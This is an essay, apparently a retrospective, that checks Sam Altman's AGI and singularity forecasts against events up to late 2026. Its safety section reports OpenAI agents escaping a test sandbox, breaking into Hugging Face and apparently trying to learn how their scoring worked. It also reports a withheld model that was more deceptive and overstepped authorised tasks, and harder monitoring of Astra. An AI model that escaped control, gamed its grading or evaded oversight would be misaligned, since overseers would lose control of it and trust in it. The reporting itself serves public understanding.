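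Mowshowitz objected mainly to the reassurance that people will adapt. He argued that people can adapt to a great deal, but not to something that kills them or to a sufficiently more capable competitor. He countered Altman with chess, Altman's own example at Davos. For a while after machines overtook people, a human and a machine together could still beat a machine alone, but eventually the human added nothing. If other work follows the same path, people's success in coping with AI as a tool is weak evidence of how they will cope when it can do the work without them.

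Wilkins reports in *Sam Altman Goes Off at AI Skeptic* that Marcus compared Altman's growing promises to those of Elizabeth Holmes, whose blood-testing company Theranos collapsed after investigators found that its leaders had deceived investors. Altman replied that OpenAI had hundreds of millions of happy users and the world's fifth-biggest website. Marcus said he would gladly praise those products "if it weren't for the hype". The comparison with Holmes was unfair because OpenAI's products plainly worked, but their popularity isn't evidence that superintelligence is close.

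Other readers were more receptive. The pro-growth newsletter Faster, Please!, in *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, took the essay seriously as an attempt to persuade as well as inform, and read its message as big but manageable change. It questioned whether the timeline was too optimistic and too short. Even Mowshowitz partly agreed with Altman. He thought AI had changed so little by then mostly because people hadn't worked out what they could do with it, which is the slow-diffusion argument. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) described the essay's thesis as AI being "all upside". That isn't quite right, since Altman expects "whole classes of jobs going away", though he spends far longer on the benefits.

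### Does smooth mean slow, or safe?

Altman wrote that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". This is true, and it undercuts the comfort he takes from it. If something doubles every year, it was half its present size a year ago and about a thousandth ten years ago. Anyone on that curve sees a flat past and a steep future, so they can't infer from a calm past how far along they are. Smoothness doesn't limit speed either, since a quantity that doubles every week follows a curve just as smooth as one that doubles every decade.

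Safety depends on how fast AI changes compared with how fast people can respond. If AI did a decade's research in a year, a government that took five years to pass and implement a law would face fifty years' worth of progress in the meantime.

Gradual release does help with some dangers, because developers can find and fix faults in weak systems while those faults do little damage. Several small steps also reveal more of these faults than one large step. Gradual release helps much less with faults that appear only above some level of ability. A system too weak to deceive its overseers will pass their checks regardless of how it would behave if it were stronger. Altman himself worried about at least one danger that could arrive gradually. In October he told the economist Tyler Cowen that AI persuading people by accident troubled him more than a deliberate takeover (*Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion,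 and the Future of Intelligence*, Conversations with Tyler, 2025).

OpenAI was more careful in November. *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) repeated Altman's points about the Turing test and the inertia of daily life, but it called the gap between how most people use AI and what AI can do "immense", which makes users' impressions a poor guide to progress. It then described two schools of thought. In one, AI is a "normal technology" that society can adjust to as it did to the printing press. In the other, superintelligence develops and spreads at unprecedented speed, and the usual kinds of regulation may not do much. OpenAI didn't choose between them. It called the risks of superintelligence "potentially catastrophic" and raised the possibility of slowing the whole field as it neared recursive self-improvement. It had also lowered its expectations for 2026 to "very small discoveries".

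### December: AGI "kinda went whooshing by"

On 11 December Altman marked OpenAI's anniversary with *Ten years* (2025), in which he called superintelligence "almost certain" within another decade and said that, in some sense, daily life would change very little. The following Tuesday he recorded an interview for the Big Technology Podcast at OpenAI's headquarters. The podcast's host, Kantrowitz, wrote about the interview in *Sam Altman on OpenAI's Plan to Win* (2025).

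Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"* quotes the main passage. Altman said that the field had got AGI wrong because "we never defined that", and proposed that everybody agree it "kinda went whooshing by". He said AGI hadn't changed the world much but would in the long term. He described the present as a fuzzy period in which some people think AGI already exists.

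OpenAI and Altman had defined AGI several times. By the loosest of those definitions, AGI may well have already arrived, but by the one in OpenAI's charter it almost certainly hadn't. Only weeks earlier, OpenAI had estimated that its systems were roughly 80% of the way to an AI researcher and acknowledged that they still had serious weaknesses.

Altman wanted a firmer threshold for superintelligence. His "candidate definition" was a system that does a better job than any person, "even with the assistance of AI", as president of the United States, chief executive of a major company or head of a very large scientific laboratory. This test is demanding because better AI also improves the performance of the people it is compared with. A system passes only once a person has nothing useful to add, as is already the case in chess.

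The test would be hard to apply to the presidency, since voters disagree about what a good president does and nobody can run the same term twice. A laboratory would be easier to judge, since it can be measured by its discoveries. Passing the test would also matter soonest there, because a system that outperformed any person at running a large AI laboratory could direct the work on its own successor.

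## 2026: AGI announced, and the claim compared with events

In December 2025 Altman proposed agreeing that AGI had gone whooshing by, but seven months later he said it was very close. In an episode of the podcast Invest Like the Best dated 28 July 2026, he said that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 made it hard for him to name anything a model couldn't do. According to the Chinese transcript in Long's *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年* (2026), he still saw two gaps: the models didn't keep learning as they worked, and they couldn't carry out complicated physical tasks on their own. He admitted that the standard for AGI had risen, since he and his colleagues would have called such a model AGI in 2019.

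That same week he said that the singularity had already begun. In an interview with the YouTube programme Relentless, he described it as a steep exponential with no single turning point (summarised in Qiezi's *奥尔特曼最新访谈*, 2026). This order is strange because people usually expect the singularity to follow AGI. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported one expert's objection that the month's most alarming event, a break-in by OpenAI's own models, didn't prove the singularity had begun.

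### "So much inertia"

In August Altman told the podcaster David Senra that he had expected GPT-4, released in 2023, to put the software business "up for grabs right away". According to Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI*, he said he had been wrong about the speed because "the economy just has so much inertia". People keep buying from the same companies and using their tools in the same way. In a Chinese translation published by Sina, he adds that he is almost glad of this because it will smooth the transition, and that everybody's timelines have been too aggressive.

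Altman offered himself as an example of inertia. OpenAI's agent Codex could handle much of his email and to-do list, but he still clicked through messages and copied text between apps as he had for 20 years. He mostly blamed the products. AI reminded him of smartphones before the iPhone, when most of the technology existed but nobody had found the design that would change people's habits. If that comparison is right, inertia slows change less reliably than he suggests, because one good product could bring about a lot of delayed change at once.

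The admission seems to clash with his remark at Davos in January 2024 that AGI would change the world much less than people think. The two are consistent if he changed his mind in the ten months after GPT-4's release, and at Stanford he came close to admitting that he had. But he didn't change it completely, since in January 2025 he still thought AI agents might noticeably change what companies produce within the year. He seems to have expected quick change when he had a particular product in mind, but his forecast of little change for society in general has been more accurate.

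### "Welcome to the AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited group of organisations on 3 September. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Fried (2026) in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. He left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. The company didn't officially call the model AGI, as Horne (2026) points out in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*.

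When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman said that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI* reports that Altman had said in a Forbes profile that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it", and a few days later told the magazine he had meant this as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one". He thought literal AGI would still take many medium-sized breakthroughs.

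Days before the launch, Altman had reportedly called AGI "an irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast. The quotation appears in *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era* (Hermes, 2026), a machine-written blog post that cites the Guardian but doesn't name the podcast, so it may be unreliable. It does sound like him, since he had already called the term sloppy and overloaded. In mid-September he accepted an interviewer's definition of AGI that was close to the charter's. But he warned in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) that arguing over whether AGI had arrived could make people "lose the magnitude of what's happening".

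In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, the technology writer M.G. Siegler called the announcement flippant and said he thought Brockman was exploiting a word that had lost its meaning. He wrote that "nothing is going to change overnight", but he expected every headline to suggest otherwise and feared that this would feed the backlash against AI. He was more impressed by another detail from the briefing, that earlier OpenAI models had played a significant part in supervising Astra's training. He argued that if such work accelerated, it would matter far more than any declaration.

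Siegler's complaint is close to Altman's 2024 forecast. Both men expected something called AGI to arrive without much visible effect, and both were excited instead about AI that improves AI. OpenAI's president had now announced an AGI era, although Altman, its chief executive, had said people would hardly notice AGI's arrival.

### DealBook again, and the "eve of the singularity"

Altman and Brockman both appeared at the DealBook Summit on 18 November, eleven weeks after Brockman's announcement, according to Constantin's *'Hard to imagine the AI industry without Jensen'* (2026). Altman said that people should keep setting the course for the future and that control could pass to AI by accident or by design. He thought that people in Silicon Valley increasingly considered or even advocated handing control over. He said that he and Brockman agreed that doing so would be a "terrible idea" but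 differed over the risks and the precautions, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026). Two years earlier, at the same event, he had said that many safety concerns don't come at the AGI moment.

Altman went further on the a16z podcast of 6 December, saying that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity" and that coming models might design nanobots or space elevators and end the common cold. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) also quotes him as wanting governments to limit how far AI may outstrip people, so that people can still understand it and predict what comes next. He wasn't very confident that developers could "push the button on full RSI", meaning recursive self-improvement, without something going wrong for people. "We are going to need limits about how fast and how far" it may go, he said. As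 a "natural-born tech accelerationist", he found this conclusion hard, and he hoped the limits wouldn't have to last forever because people would get smarter too.

### Did AGI come sooner than most people expected?

AGI had very probably arrived by September 2026 if it means the competence of a median human, as Altman once defined it. The case that Astra is AGI is weaker under the charter's stricter definition. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, reports that Astra completed 72.6% of the tasks in part of OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at about 40 minutes each. Its predecessor completed 65.7% at 75 minutes each. That is fast progress, but an employee who failed more than a quarter of such tasks would need supervision.

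OpenAI also reported that Astra scored 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning about unfamiliar problems. Other leading models scored far lower in ordinary runs. Franzen notes that OpenAI ran Astra inside its own software, and that Nvidia had reached 100% on the test's public problems in August with a system built around a model. Businesses can build such systems too, so the score is still some evidence of usefulness, but it is weaker evidence of how far Astra itself was ahead of its rivals.

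Physical work is the more serious obstacle. Altman had named it as a gap in July, and the September demonstrations were tasks such as formatting a contract, building a game and booking a tennis court. Much paid work is done away from a computer. Brockman's announcement is easier to defend if "economically valuable work" means work done on a computer, but the charter doesn't include that restriction.

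Gary Marcus was right that AGI wouldn't arrive in 2025, even by Brockman's dating. Still, progress surprised professional AI forecasters. In November the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) sharply shortened its forecasts, and the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW's *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026). Altman's "sooner than most people think" was a good prediction about capabilities, whether or not Astra counts as AGI.

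### Has the world gone on in mostly the same way?

The US economy looked fairly ordinary at the end of 2026. Unemployment was 4.0% in November, though hiring had stalled (HRD America, *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*, 2026). Output per hour was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year before, at the low end of its two-year range (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...*, 2026). The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in that quarter (Axios, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, 2026). Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026 (Fortune, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, 2026).

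None of these totals can isolate AI's effect. The layoff count, about 5,000 a month, depends on the reasons companies give. It can include cuts that firms blame on AI but would have made anyway, and it misses firms that stop hiring because of AI. Goldman also estimated that construction employment tied to data centres was 319,000 jobs above trend. AI can therefore destroy some jobs and create others, and unemployment reflects only the net effect, combined with the effects of interest rates, trade and other factors.

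The growth figure has a similar problem. Part of the 4.3% came from investment in data centres, which counts as output when companies build them, even if they are little used later. This investment is a better measure of what investors expect from AI than of what AI has achieved. Productivity is also hard to interpret. If AI made 5% of all working hours 20% more productive over a year, it would add about one percentage point to national productivity growth. Growth of 2.1% could therefore include a full point from AI or nothing from it.

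The figures rule out the sudden collapse of employment that many people feared from AGI. They fit Altman's forecast of a quiet beginning, but they would also fit if AGI hadn't arrived. He has since made the economic test harder to apply. On the a16z podcast he said that AI was so deflationary that "GDP may go down" while people's lives got much better. That is possible, because statistics tend to miss much of the benefit when a service becomes nearly free. But in 2024 he had forecast first no change in growth and then faster growth, so his statements are now consistent with any result.

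In 2026, an unreleased OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and Altman told Fortune that he hadn't expected this so soon. In October, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions, which is half of another Millennium problem, as Kagan-Kans (2026) recounts in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*. These results had no visible effect on total employment or economic growth, which is good evidence for Altman's view that AI can become astonishingly capable while most people's days stay the same. But mathematics is a somewhat favorable test of that view, because few jobs depend on new proofs.

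Banking and private messages depend on cryptography. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, 2026). They withheld their methods, told the US government, and said there was no immediate threat to the public. In October, Altman had warned of "many more serious vulnerabilities than we expect" in software generally (Cheeky Pint, *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*).

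The same inertia that delays AI's effect on jobs would make an attack of this kind worse. A company has to reorganise its work before it can use AI productively, but an attacker can exploit a weakness as soon as they learn of it. Repair is slow because thousands of organisations have to replace old systems.

### Did the safety problems wait?

In July, weeks before Brockman announced AGI, OpenAI agents escaped their test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 700 agents had joined the attack, and that they seemed mainly to want to learn how the evaluation was scored. Altman told Fortune that the break-in was OpenAI's biggest single wake-up call. In July he had said that if AI kept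 advancing so quickly, developers might have to slow down to give society time to adapt.

Altman's sentence about safety is true only if read very literally. Nothing dangerous happened at the "AGI moment" of 3 September, but he had meant that many dangers would come later, and the break-in came earlier. The break-in also showed a limit of his argument for releasing AI step by step, because the system escaped before OpenAI had released it and the public had no chance to adjust.

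OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is more favourable to Altman's claim. The company had planned to release the model in October, but its safety chief said it fell short in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI found the fault and held the model back, which is how a gradual approach should work.

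It works only while developers can see what their models are doing, though. Fried reports that OpenAI acknowledged the first Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight, and called the decline serious. After at least 80 incidents, California's attorney general asked for a court order to stop OpenAI's agents escaping from test environments, according to EconoTimes. Outside checks are also limited. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that the US review before Astra's release was voluntary and that Europe has no such review. None of these events was the catastrophe Altman imagined in 2015, but loss of control on a small scale is already a practical problem, so this part of the DealBook statement has held up least well.

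### How long is the "long continuation"?

The answer depends almost entirely on when AGI arrived. The table shows the time from each suggested date to the December 2026 podcast on which Altman spoke of the eve of the singularity.

| Date of AGI | Basis for the date | Time until the "eve" |
|---|---|---|
| By December 2024 | Vahid Kazemi's claim that OpenAI had "already achieved AGI" | At least 2 years |
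| By December 2025 | Altman's proposal that AGI had whooshed by | At least 1 year |
| September 2026 | Brockman's "AGI era" | 3 months |
| Not yet | A strict reading of OpenAI's charter | Hasn't started |

Altman's forecast of superintelligence between early 2030 and late 2032 is the better guide to how long the continuation will be. Measured from September 2026, it leaves three and a half to six years. Three months would not be a long continuation, but it would be unfair to hold him to that figure, because "eve" can mean a longer period and he has used "singularity" loosely. His July statement, for example, puts the start of the singularity before Brockman's AGI.

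The AI Futures Project, which has shorter timelines, gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If it does, that will happen less than 16 months after Brockman's AGI, sooner than the end of the "couple of years" in which Altman expected little to happen.

### What sets the pace from here

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will arrive only as fast as people and institutions can change. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, which would explain how the same year could bring both Millennium Prize proofs and ordinary productivity figures. They accept Altman's point about inertia. They also take seriously the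 idea of AI automating AI research, but they don't assume that it ends in superintelligence, so they don't support that part of Altman's account.

The AI Futures Project accepts that second half but disagrees that getting there will be slow. Its forecasters think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. They think that ordinary firms' slowness to change would hardly delay this.

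Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, rejects the reassurance about safety. He told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years, Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). The worry is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and models are learning to game the grading. The agents at Hugging Face, whose apparent aim was to learn how their test was scored, are an example, but they are weak evidence for a takeover, which would require far greater abilities and a much longer loss of control.

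Much of this disagreement depends on whether AI research is more like mathematics or more like running a company. Some research questions have checkable answers, such as whether a program runs faster or a model scores higher. Choosing which ideas deserve months of computing time is more open-ended. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI put its coding agents' success at 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Such large gaps favour Kapoor and his colleagues' view for now, since people remain the bottleneck wherever the agents fail. The gaps could close quickly, however. OpenAI is trying to close them, and in October 2025 it set itself the goal of "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*.

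Altman now shares the first group's belief in inertia and enough of the second group's expectations to want limits on automated research. At DealBook in 2024 he forecast that a long continuation between AGI and superintelligence would happen on its own, but by December 2026 he was asking governments to help bring it about.
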